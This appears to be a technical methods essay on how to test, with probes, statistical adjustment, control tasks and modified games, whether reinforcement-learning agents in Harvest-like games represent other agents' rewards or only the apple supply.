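In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) generalize this comparison to any baseline and any kind of probe. They train one probe on the baseline together with the activations, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The result is the difference between the two scores.

An older method compares a probe trained on the activations alone with one trained on the baseline alone, which can hide what a network adds to the baseline. Suppose a network encodes only the part of the others' reward that raised the score from 0.81 to 0.84. A probe on its activations alone scores 0.03, which is 0.78 below the density baseline, so the network appears to encode almost nothing useful. Conditional probing measures the 0.03 gain. In the language model ELMo, the older method measured 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech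 in one layer and 0.16 in the next. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the model's input layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from information that the input layer already supplied.

A network computes its activations from its observations, so in information-theoretic terms the activations can't add anything to a full record of those observations. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, meaning what a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. With linear probes, activations show a gain over the baseline if the network has turned a quantity into a form those probes can read, even if the baseline contained the same quantity in another form.

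This matters in Harvest because income is not a straight-line function of apples. An isolated patch of five squares under the Melting Pot growth rule is an example. If the patch is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to five, and agents eat each new apple as it appears, the number of apples completely determines the expected income. But a straight line through that number explains only 7% of the variance in expected income, because growth peaks at three apples. A network that encodes the patch's growth rate would therefore seem to encode much more than density, although it has only put density in a more useful form.

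The layout of the apples causes a similar problem. A map-wide count doesn't show how many apples are within reach of the other agents, so a network that encodes apples near each neighbour will predict reward better than the count does. A better baseline uses a flexible model to predict reward from the number of apples within several distances of each agent and the state of each patch. The researcher can train that model on separate episodes and give its prediction to both linear probes as an extra input.

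Even then, the choice of model matters. Kramár and colleagues predicted players' future rewards from the state of a Harvest game. On held-out episodes, a plain multi-layer network had a mean squared error of 1,485, while a convolutional network, which suits spatial layouts, had 1,205. This 19% reduction is larger than the 16% in the invented example, and it came entirely from modelling the same facts better. In Cleanup, the difference was only about 3%.

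### When the log counts the wrong apples

Adjustment also fails if the researcher's measure of density is noisy. The reliability of a measure, α, is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure. Suppose a network encodes density exactly and nothing else, while the researcher adjusts for a measure with reliability α. The network's activations would then explain this share of the leftover variance:

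ρ²(1 − α) / (1 − ρ²α)

| Reliability of the density measure | Density and reward correlate at 0.9 | Density and reward correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 6% |

At a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.9, the pure density-tracker has a partial correlation of about 0.68 (the square root of 46%) with the others' reward. A reader who trusted the adjustment would wrongly conclude that the network closely tracks the others' welfare.

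Reliability can matter even though a game log counts apples exactly, because the log may count the wrong apples. If the others' income depends on the apples near them, but the researcher adjusts for the number on the whole map, the map-wide count acts as a noisy measure of the local one. A squared correlation of 0.8 between the two counts has the same effect as a reliability of 0.8, provided that the map-wide count predicts income only through the local one.

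Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the error with simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. The correlation between the two was 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, the relationship was still statistically significant 92% of the time after adjusting for the ratings.

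A larger sample makes this worse, because the false remainder becomes easier to detect. With 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 76% for a test that should have 5%. A probing study can easily record more than 30,000 steps. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly but require assumptions about how the measures relate to the underlying quantities. If the reliability is unknown, a researcher can calculate how low it would have to be to explain the result. For the gain from 0.81 to 0.84, that threshold is about 0.96. Any less reliable measure would let a pure density-tracker do at least as well, so a gain of this size is weak evidence unless the density measure is almost perfect.

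The adjustment is an estimate, so the final result should include its uncertainty. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether language models had seen particular benchmark questions during training, and corrected for surface differences between the sets of text. The correction worked in simulations, where Braun measured exactly the variable that caused the surface differences, but on real text the measure was only a proxy. When Braun re-estimated the correction on different splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. Including this variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. In a game, researchers can include this uncertainty by resampling whole episodes and refitting both the density baseline and the probe each time.

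### Matching and stratifying

A researcher can compare recorded steps with the same density instead of modelling how density affects income. In stratification, the researcher sorts the steps into bins by density, time and position, and scores the probe within each bin. In matching, the researcher pairs steps that agree on these variables but differ in the other agents' reward. Neither method requires assuming that income varies linearly with density, and both make it easy to see which comparisons the result depends on.

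Density still varies within each bin. If density follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.9 with reward, a pure density-tracker explains 61% of the variance in reward within bins with two equal-sized bins, 31% with five and 15% with ten. Ten bins would therefore leave a false signal almost as large as the 16% in the earlier example. Adjusting for density within each bin as well should remove most of it.

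Finer bins leave fewer samples in each bin. Ten levels of density, ten periods of the episode and four regions for one neighbour make 400 bins. A hundred episodes contain 100,000 steps, but if each episode provides only about ten independent samples, as in the earlier example of slowly changing signals, each bin has an average of 2.5. Including the regions of six neighbours would make 409,600 bins, more than there are steps.

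Many bins will also have nothing to compare. In a group that strips its orchard by step 500, no late moment has a full orchard, so the researcher can't separate the late steps from the bare orchard. The remaining matches may come from unusual moments, such as when a neighbour earns a lot in a poor orchard by guarding the last good patch, and the result may then not hold for ordinary play.

Selecting a matched subset can inflate the score. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, decoded people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size, since men's brains are larger on average. When they dropped people until brain size no longer differed between the groups, the decoder scored higher than it should have. Their simulations showed that this happened because the selection tended to remove the people who were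 hardest to classify. A probing study that discards steps until density and reward are uncorrelated could inflate its score in the same way. Running the whole selection on simulated activations that encode only density would show how large the inflation is.

### Removing density from the activations

Another approach is to remove density from the activations and probe what remains. The simplest way is to predict each activation from density with a linear regression and keep only the residual. When Snoek and colleagues fitted such a regression to their full dataset, their decoder performed worse than expected, sometimes significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they refitted the regression within each fold of the cross-validation. For a game, this means estimating the regression on the training episodes and applying it unchanged to the test episodes.

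The probe trained after the regression should be linear too. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case by regressing the target itself out of the features. They trained a decision tree to predict which bank customers would open a deposit account, and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the target should have made prediction harder, but the AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features so that they contained no information about the target, the removal raised the AUC from 0.48 to 0.99. The regression had shifted the features by tiny amounts that depended on the target, which the tree could detect. A linear classifier got worse after the removal.

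Hamdan and colleagues also found signs of leakage in five of ten datasets where the confounds were weaker, with correlations to the target of 0.2 to 0.8. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a probable real case, in which scores on a cognitive test became slightly easier to predict after the researchers removed sex, age and education. Apple density with a correlation of 0.9 would be close to the extreme case.

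Concept erasure aims for a stronger guarantee. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest linear change to a set of activations that prevents every linear probe from predicting a chosen concept. It shows that such probes fail exactly when every activation has zero covariance with the concept. Erasing density should therefore stop a pure density-tracker from passing as welfare-tracking. But others' reward also has a strong correlation with density, so erasure removes much of that as well:

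| What the network encodes | R² of a probe for others' reward | Leftover variance explained beyond density | R² after erasing density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | 0.81 | 0% | 0 |
| Others' reward only | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Both, in separate units | 1.00 | 100% | 0.19 |

These figures assume a correlation of 0.9 and a perfect measure of density. The middle row shows the worst failure. If a network's only relevant unit tracks the other agents' reward, that unit covaries with density, and a linear eraser can remove the covariance only by deleting the unit. Erasure then gives the same result for a perfect welfare-tracker and a pure density-tracker, while conditional probing separates them completely. Regressing density out of the unit is less destructive, because it subtracts the actual density at each step and leaves an R² of 0.19.

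An eraser that preserves more information doesn't help. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed one that preserves the covariance between the activations and a second quantity, which here would be the others' reward. It requires the two quantities to occupy different directions in the activations, so it can't separate them in a network with a single unit. They also proved that erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions from a new linear probe trained without regularization. Their method is more useful when the rest of the network stays frozen and the researcher wants to see how its behaviour changes.

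Older erasure methods can do more damage. Null-space projection trains a probe for the unwanted concept, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that the probe can use features of a correlated task even when the concept's own features would predict it perfectly. They then applied the method to text classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, and it fell faster when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. The drop was therefore not evidence that the classifier used the concept. In Harvest, using this method to remove apple density could also delete an agent's representation of its neighbours' rewards, making it look as if the agent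 had relied on apple density.

Passing the test after erasure doesn't show that the remaining signal is free of density either. In the network in the table's last row, W − 0.9D survives erasure. Among moments with the same reward, this quantity falls as density rises, so a probe can still detect density. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that linear erasure always has this problem when the concept and the task are associated yes-or-no labels and the activations still carry linear information about the task. Erasing the concept across all cases then leaves linear traces of it among cases with the same task label. They found such traces in chest X-rays, where 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without a tube. After they erased chest-tube information from a network's representations, probes could still detect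 the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

Their alternative removes only the differences within each task group. In Harvest, it would erase whatever varies with density among moments when the other agents earn the same. With the invented numbers, this would give an R² of 0 for the network that encodes only density and 1.00 for the other two, which is correct for all three. It would still fail on a network whose only relevant unit mixes density and reward, because it would delete the whole unit. It could also miss resource features that the density measure doesn't capture, such as the apples near one neighbour.

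### Adjusting for too much

An adjustment should use only variables from the start of the window or earlier, not everything in the log. In Harvest, the final stock and the growth partly result from what the others ate. Together with the starting stock and the probed agent's own share, they exactly determine the total the others ate, so adjusting for all four leaves no variance to explain.

Even that can remove the target. As Kramár and colleagues point out, if the current state of a game, including its players, fixes the probabilities of everything that follows, then expected future rewards depend only on that state. In symbols,

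E[W | s, π] = g(s, π)

where s is the full state, including the agents' memories, and π is the set of all their policies. Kramár and colleagues' Cleanup networks even received each player's type, since some players had learned with an extra reward for cleaning waste and others with a penalty for it. A baseline that knows g leaves only luck, which the probed agent can't foresee either. A perfect welfare-tracker would then show no gain, just like an agent that represents nothing.

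There is a fact about whether an agent tracks others' welfare or resources, even though welfare, in the sense of expected rewards, is nothing more than a combination of apples, positions, time and policies. This answers the more general objection that the two can't be distinguished because welfare adds no extra ingredient for the agent to detect. A rectangle's area is nothing more than a combination of its width and height, but a gauge that follows area differs from one that follows width, because their readings differ when the height changes. Similarly, a welfare-tracking agent has a variable that follows g, the combination of state and policies that determines what the others will earn, whereas an agent that tracks only density has a variable that follows one of the inputs to g.

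Statistical adjustment cannot separate welfare from resources if only one input varies in the recordings. For example, if five Cleanup agents always divide the work in the same way and the river's pollution alone determines what they earn, a variable that follows pollution and one that follows expected reward differ only in scale. Any claim that an agent tracks welfare is therefore relative to the inputs that varied.

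The choice of what to adjust for depends on which rival explanation the researcher wants to rule out. Snoek and colleagues make the same point about brain scans, where one study's confound can be another study's target. A selfish agent has its own reasons to represent the apple supply, the time left and its own prospects, so these belong in the baseline. Whether a neighbour can eat, and whether it tends to hold back, are part of what makes its reward high or low, and the baseline should leave them out. The apples near each neighbour are harder to classify. A selfish agent may represent them to judge its competition, but a welfare-tracking agent would need them to work out what the neighbour will earn. One solution is to extend the baseline in stages and report the gain at each:

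| The baseline contains | What could still produce a gain |
|---|---|
| Map-wide density and time | Own prospects, local apples, positions or others' reward |
| Also the agent's own expected reward | Local apples, positions or others' reward |
| Also each neighbour's position and nearby apples | A neighbour's habits or condition, or others' reward |
| The full state and every agent's policy | Nothing that any agent could know in advance |

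A gain that remains after the third stage is the strongest result adjustment can give, if the measures are good enough. If the gain disappears when the researcher adds positions and nearby apples, the agent may have represented only those variables, or it may have used them to estimate what its neighbours would earn.

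## Control tasks and comparison networks

Researchers can also test for welfare-tracking by training the probe on a substitute target, called a control task, or on a different network, and seeing how much its score drops. A control task rules out resource-tracking only if a probe of an agent that tracks only resources would score as well on it as on the real target, and the best-known kind of control task doesn't meet this requirement.

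### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly gave each distinct word one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because this assignment ignores grammar, a probe can get the labels right only by recognizing each word and remembering its label, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data.

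Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on parts of speech and 21.6 points on random labels. A probe that can memorize arbitrary labels for most words could also have memorized their parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of the memorization with almost no loss of part-of-speech accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably help.

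The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on its second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorize.

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes the target. This inference holds only if memorization is the only other explanation for the probe's success. In the earlier example, a Harvest network encodes only apple density, and a probe uses that density to predict the others' rewards with an R² of 0.81. If researchers shuffle the rewards at random across all steps, density no longer predicts them and the probe scores about 0. Its selectivity is therefore 0.81, as high as it could be, although the network represents nothing about the other agents.

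Random labels can still reveal when a probe is exploiting the label distribution. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes on six language models seemed to decode the colour of an object, but none did clearly better than its control. One scored 82% on the real colours and 88% on the random ones. With only about eight colours, a probe could do well by learning which labels were common. A Harvest probe could do the same with a label such as "this neighbour eats on this step", which is false about 97% of the time in some groups.

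### Position in a chain of thought

Belinkov points out that Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of single words and is harder to apply elsewhere. They tied the control labels to word identity because a probe could exploit it. By the same reasoning, a control for some other variable should tie its labels to that variable.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, addressed position in the reasoning as a possible confound. They studied two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the model's internal state at one point in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. Linear probes predicted from the copied state whether that answer would be correct. But states from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones,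 so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone.

They used two controls. The origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, so a probe can solve it only by working out the position. The within-position control shuffles the real outcomes among the states at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. These are the average AUC scores over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is guessing:

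| Model | Real outcomes | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The within-position control estimates the score the probe could reach using position alone. For Llama this is 0.552, so most of the real probe's advantage over guessing comes from something other than position. The origin control scores higher because position completely determines its labels, whereas in the real data position only changes the chance of success.

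All 50 probes beat their within-position controls, though not always convincingly. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe scored 0.524 and its control 0.482. The probe's selectivity is the gap between these scores, and almost half of it comes from the control happening to score below chance.

The shuffle also breaks links other than the one between position and outcome. Some questions may be easier than others at every position, so a probe that detected only how easy a question is would still beat the within-position control. The same limitation applies in Harvest, where a shuffle that controls for apple density does not control for the agent's own prospects.

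### Controls for density, time and position

To adapt the origin control to Harvest, a researcher would sort the recorded steps into bins by apple density, time and a neighbour's position, then give each bin one random label. This control works poorly for density. Suppose there are ten equal-sized density bins and the network encodes only density. A linear probe can't fit ten arbitrary labels with a straight line, so its R² on the control would average about 0.11. On the real rewards, which rise steadily with density, it scores 0.81. The difference, a selectivity of 0.70, would again make a pure density-tracker look like a welfare-tracker.

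Shuffling the real rewards within bins avoids this, because the shuffled rewards still rise with density. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded steps into bins by density, time and position, without looking at the activations or the rewards.
2. Shuffle the rewards among the steps in each bin, separately for training and test episodes.
3. Train a new probe on the shuffled rewards, with the same form and the same regularization as the real probe.
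4. Repeat this with many different shuffles and count how often the control probe scores at least as well as the real one.

A pure density-tracker scores 0.81 on both the real rewards and rewards shuffled within very narrow density bins. With only ten bins, its score on the shuffled rewards falls to about 0.74, because shuffling destroys the link between density and reward inside each bin. A researcher can prevent most of this drop by predicting each reward from the exact density, shuffling only the prediction errors within the bins, and adding them back to the predictions.

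Statisticians call the general method a local permutation test. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, show that its false-positive rate stays near the intended level if the distribution of the activations or of the rewards hardly changes within a bin. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, according to a proof they cite, any test that limits false positives for every continuous distribution is no better than chance at detecting a real relationship.

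Earlier work recommended about n^(2/5) bins for n independent samples. A hundred Harvest episodes with about ten independent samples each would allow only 16 bins, far too few to control for density, time and position together. Chen and colleagues instead choose the bins from the data. They show that even with two samples per bin, a test loses only limited power if the samples in each bin have similar confounder values and the distributions change smoothly. A researcher could therefore pair moments that have nearly the same density, time and positions but come from different episodes, and swap the rewards within each pair at random.

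As with matching, close pairs become rarer with more confounders. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) notes a similar difficulty in choosing bins. If the paired moments differ in density, the false signal returns.

Real rewards summed over 50 steps change slowly, but shuffling individual steps makes them jump from one step to the next. The control probe then can't benefit from chance correlations with other slowly changing quantities, which might help the real probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) kept the order intact by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task where position alone allowed 50% accuracy, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. That shuffle controls only for position in the sequence, as does comparing a Harvest episode with other episodes. To control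 for density too, a researcher could swap reward records only between episodes in which the orchard emptied at about the same rate.

### Error reduction for continuous rewards

Hewitt and Liang subtract one accuracy from another, but rewards are quantities, not categories. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, define a measure for such targets, called probe error reduction:

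error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task)

Researchers trained probes to predict facts about places from language models' representations of the places' names, with randomly shuffled facts as the control. They scored each probe by the reduction in its error relative to the control's. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than its control scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. A linear probe on the older system Word2Vec scored 0.498 for cities' locations, so its error was about half the control's. For countries' populations it scored −0.242, so its error was 24% larger than the control's.

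The measure is also more consistent than plain selectivity when the control is a within-bin shuffle. If density and reward have a correlation of 0.9 and the density bins are very narrow, three networks would give these results:

| What the network encodes | R² on real rewards | R² on rewards shuffled within bins | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
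| Others' reward only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Both, in separate units | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1 |

The second and third networks represent the other agents' rewards equally well, but the third has lower selectivity because it also encodes density, which improves its score on the control task. Both networks score 1 on error reduction. For a network that encodes density exactly, error reduction equals the share of the remaining variance explained after a statistical adjustment for density.

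Both measures are misleading if the control probe overfits. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed networks that learn to simulate Atari games. On shuffled labels from Breakout, the probes' R² was about −0.5, so their squared error was about 1.5 times that of always guessing the mean. A probe that always guessed the mean would therefore reduce error by about a third compared with such a control.

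Selectivity has the same weakness. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found that its control probes could not predict labels for items missing from their training data. On some tasks, this made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. On two others, selectivity was negative throughout the language models' training, though it rose steadily. Researchers should report both scores along with the difference, and should cap the control's error at the error from guessing the mean.

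### Rival targets

Another kind of control uses a real quantity from the game that an agent might represent instead of the others' rewards. A researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict the total number of apples, or the number the probed agent will later eat, and compares its score with the score for the others' rewards. In the running example, probes on the network that encodes only density score 1.00 for density and 0.81 for the others' rewards, while probes on the network that encodes only reward score 0.81 for density and 1.00 for the others' rewards.

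Real scores are harder to compare because luck affects what agents eat but not how many apples are on the map now. A probe could therefore score higher on apples even if the agent had an excellent estimate of the others' prospects. Dividing each score by the best score any predictor could achieve makes the comparison fairer. Replays from saved states can provide an estimate of that best score.

A high probe score on the agent's own future reward is also unsurprising. In the landmark game of *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?*, probes generally predicted an agent's own destination better than the other agents' destinations, because the network has to choose that agent's movements. A selfish Harvest agent should likewise carry more information about its own reward than about its neighbours' rewards. It is more useful to check whether the errors of the probe for a neighbour's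 reward correlate with the agent's own reward. For example, the probe might overestimate the neighbour's reward whenever the probed agent is about to do well.

The number of apples out of every agent's reach is a stricter rival target. If agents move one square per step, they can't eat an apple more than ten squares away within the next ten steps. Suppose two recorded moments have the same apples within reach, but one has 20 more apples out of reach. The other agents should earn the same over the next ten steps in both cases. A probe that had learned to add one point for every 20 apples on the map would predict one point more for the moment with the extra apples.

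To run this test on a whole recording, a researcher would:

1. Train the probe on the others' rewards over ten steps and keep its weights fixed.
2. Count the apples within ten moves of any agent, and separately those beyond everyone's reach.
3. Measure how the probe's predictions change with the unreachable apples when the reachable ones stay the same.

The probed agent must see the unreachable apples or have seen them recently. Few squares are both in view and more than ten moves away, so including apples seen in the last five steps may provide more cases. A positive result is evidence of resource-tracking, but a negative result could also come from an agent that represents only the apples near each neighbour.

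### When the control depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang's method assumes that accuracy on random labels depends on the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by training probes on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They also tried prompting, which learns a prefix that makes the language model output the answer itself. On the control task, where each word has a random label, the methods had these accuracies:

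| Method | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

The control scores depend on the network as well as the method. On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe, so it seemed the most prone to learning the task by itself. Results on the network with random weights suggested the opposite. Prompting identified real parts of speech 13.1% of the time, barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most common answer, while the linear probe reached 38.8%.

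This objection matters when comparing Harvest agents. Training may give one agent a clearer representation of density, time and position than another, which would raise its control score. Its selectivity would then be lower even if both represented other agents' rewards equally well, as in the running example.

Alongside random labels, Braun's *Excess Separability* requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface features of the text, such as length, punctuation and short character sequences. This control depends much less on the probed network, because all the features except averaged word embeddings come from outside it. In Harvest, the equivalent is the best available predictor of the others' rewards from the logged apples, times and positions. The probe then has to predict those rewards better than an observer could from the confounds, regardless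 of which labels the probe can memorize.

Simply subtracting this predictor's score can produce false positives. In Braun's simulations, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 99% as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200. With so many features and limited data, the surface-feature classifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison. Giving a Harvest baseline every detail of the map could weaken it in the same way.

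Braun's remedy is to compare layers using weights that sum to zero, which cancels any baseline shared by all layers. The comparison then measures how the score changes with depth rather than how much a network encodes. It also needs a correction, because surface features may be easier to decode in some layers than in others. In one simulation where they became easier to decode with depth, the uncorrected comparison gave false positives 72% of the time. For a single layer of a Harvest agent, a simpler check is to run the whole analysis on simulated activations that encode only density, time and position, where a result above zero means the baseline is too weak.

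### Raw observations and untrained networks

A probe on the raw observations measures how much of the score can be achieved without the agent's activations. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probes on a puzzle-playing agent's activations far outperformed such a baseline at predicting the agent's future moves. Using a 3-by-3 patch instead of one square improved the baseline considerably but hardly improved the probes on the activations. A baseline that receives too little of the observation can therefore exaggerate how much the activations add.

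Zhang's Breakout results show how the comparison separates easy targets from hard ones. A linear probe on the pixels predicted the paddle's position with an R² of 0.999, the same as a probe on the trained network, so the paddle score was not evidence that training had added anything. For the ball's horizontal position, the pixel probe scored −1.31 and the probe on the best network layer scored 0.85. The negative score suggests that the pixel probe overfitted, so the pixels may contain more information about the ball than the probe recovered.

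In Harvest, a linear probe on raw observations can count the visible apples if they have a distinctive colour, because it can give every pixel of that colour the same weight. Raw observations are therefore a good control for visible apple supply. They are a weaker control for apples near a particular neighbour, because finding those requires combining the positions of apples and agents. If the agent has memory, the baseline also needs past observations. Otherwise the agent's network could outperform the baseline just by retaining what was visible ten steps earlier.

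An untrained network has the same structure as the agent but random weights. It passes on much of its input, and if it has memory, it also retains some recent input and may drift over time. Such networks can be strong baselines. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word representations, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) found that, on particle-detector data, probes on untrained networks were already much better than a naive classifier, and that the benefit of training depended on the type of network.

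The amount of probe training data also affects the comparison between trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which the two gave almost the same accuracy with plenty of data, but the trained networks were clearly better with less. A Harvest study could train the probe on 20, 100 and 400 episodes and compare the networks at each size. An advantage over untrained networks would show that the agent had learned something relevant, but not that it tracks welfare, because a selfish agent also learns to represent apples and its own prospects.

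### Agents with different training

An agent trained alone learns about apples, time and its own prospects, but not about other agents. If a probe predicts the others' rewards equally well from its network and from the network of an agent trained in a group, group training has added nothing that the probe can detect. A poor probe score on the network of the agent trained alone is harder to interpret, because that network has never received images of other agents and may respond to them erratically.

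Training the comparison agent among players that move around but never eat would reduce this problem. Its network would receive images of other agents, but their rewards would always be zero. Belinkov describes a similar experiment with language networks, in which probes could sometimes decode a property even though it had the same value in every training example and so could not help with the task. A probe might likewise predict the others' rewards from a Harvest network even if representing them did not help the network during training.

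Comparing selfish agents with agents that share rewards tests whether a direct reason to track others makes a difference. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a partial precedent in Cleanup, where Hughes and colleagues removed some agents' ability to clean and also gave the others a small group reward. Changing only the reward would be better for probing, because agents that can't clean also have less reason to represent the river.

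The probe may score higher on reward-sharing agents because their networks represent other agents' rewards better, or because it is reading the agents' forecasts of their own training reward, which include other agents' rewards. The comparison also needs several training runs of each kind of agent, because runs with identical settings can end very differently. A thousand test episodes from one selfish and one sharing agent still provide only one example of each.

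### Using the same recordings for every network

The networks being compared must process the same recorded episodes, because different policies produce different correlations between apples and rewards. Suppose a selfish agent and a reward-sharing agent both encode only apple density, and each plays in its own group. With the earlier invented figures, the selfish agent's probe would have an R² of 0.80 if its group's orchard empties in every episode, while the sharing agent's probe would have an R² of 0.06 if its group's orchard stays well stocked. The selfish agent would then seem much better at tracking the others' welfare.

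How a group keeps its orchard stocked can also affect how evenly its members earn. If agents do it by excluding competitors, as *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports of ordinary trained agents, some earn nothing for a while even though apples are plentiful. In a group that shares rewards and limits its picking, incomes might be more even at the same apple density.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared three kinds of networks that predict how an environment will change, using the same recordings for all three. For each environment, a separate random policy produced 1,000 episodes, and they assigned each whole episode to either the training or the test set. They reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error on shuffled targets. It was 0–7% for positions in most conditions, and 3–22% for velocities.

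In Harvest, a researcher would record all of one player's observations, feed them in order to each network, and ignore the actions the network chooses. If a network also takes its previous action or reward as input, those should come from the recording too. The researcher would then train a probe on each network, using the same episodes and labels, and tune each probe's regularization separately because the networks may differ in size.

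Recordings from random play would be a poor choice for Harvest, since apples stay plentiful when agents move at random. Recordings from a mixture of selfish, reward-sharing and random groups would cover more situations, and the probes would be scored separately on each source. Some of these situations will be unfamiliar to any given network. An agent from a group that always strips its orchard has rarely encountered a full one late in an episode, so its probe might do badly there because the network has had little training on such states.

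In the table below, "partly" means that a control reduces a confound without removing it. The comparisons between networks assume shared recordings.

| Control | Memorization by the probe | Apple density | Time | Positions | Own prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards shuffled across all steps | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| One random label per bin | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rewards shuffled within narrow bins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if binned |
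| Rival target: total apples | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rival target: own future reward | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Rival target: apples near no agent | No | Yes, for map-wide density | No | No | No |
| Best predictor from logged variables | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if logged |
| Raw observations | Partly | Visible apples only | No | Partly | No |
| Untrained network | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
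| Agent trained among players that never eat | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Selfish agents against reward-sharing agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No, if the forecast includes shared rewards |

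## Test environments that separate others' reward from resources

If apple supply and the others' reward always vary together in ordinary play, statistical adjustments and control tasks can't separate them. A researcher who controls the game can change it to break this link. Some published games already break links of this kind, though each leaves other links in place.

### Items that pay or cost someone else

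In Coins, two players share a room where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two moments can therefore be identical except for the colour of the coin that the probed agent takes. The agent earns 1 point and one coin disappears either way, but its partner loses 2 points only if the coin has the partner's colour. Neither the number of coins taken nor the agent's own reward from the coin predicts this loss.

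In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found that pairs trained on a common reward took about 164 coins of their own colours and earned 164 points in total, while pairs trained on individual rewards took about 101 and earned 39. Each coin of the wrong colour lowers the pair's total by 1, so if both figures cover the whole pair, the pairs trained on individual rewards also took about 62 wrong-coloured coins. They then collected about 163 coins in all, almost as many as the common-reward pairs, but earned about a quarter of the reward.

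In ordinary play of Coins, the two players' rewards are still correlated, but negatively rather than positively as in Harvest. If both players take coins at the same average rate, independently and regardless of colour, their rewards over any period have a correlation of −2/3. A probe trained in this game could therefore explain 44% of the variance in the partner's reward by using the agent's own reward with its sign reversed. Comparing single coins of different colours avoids this problem.

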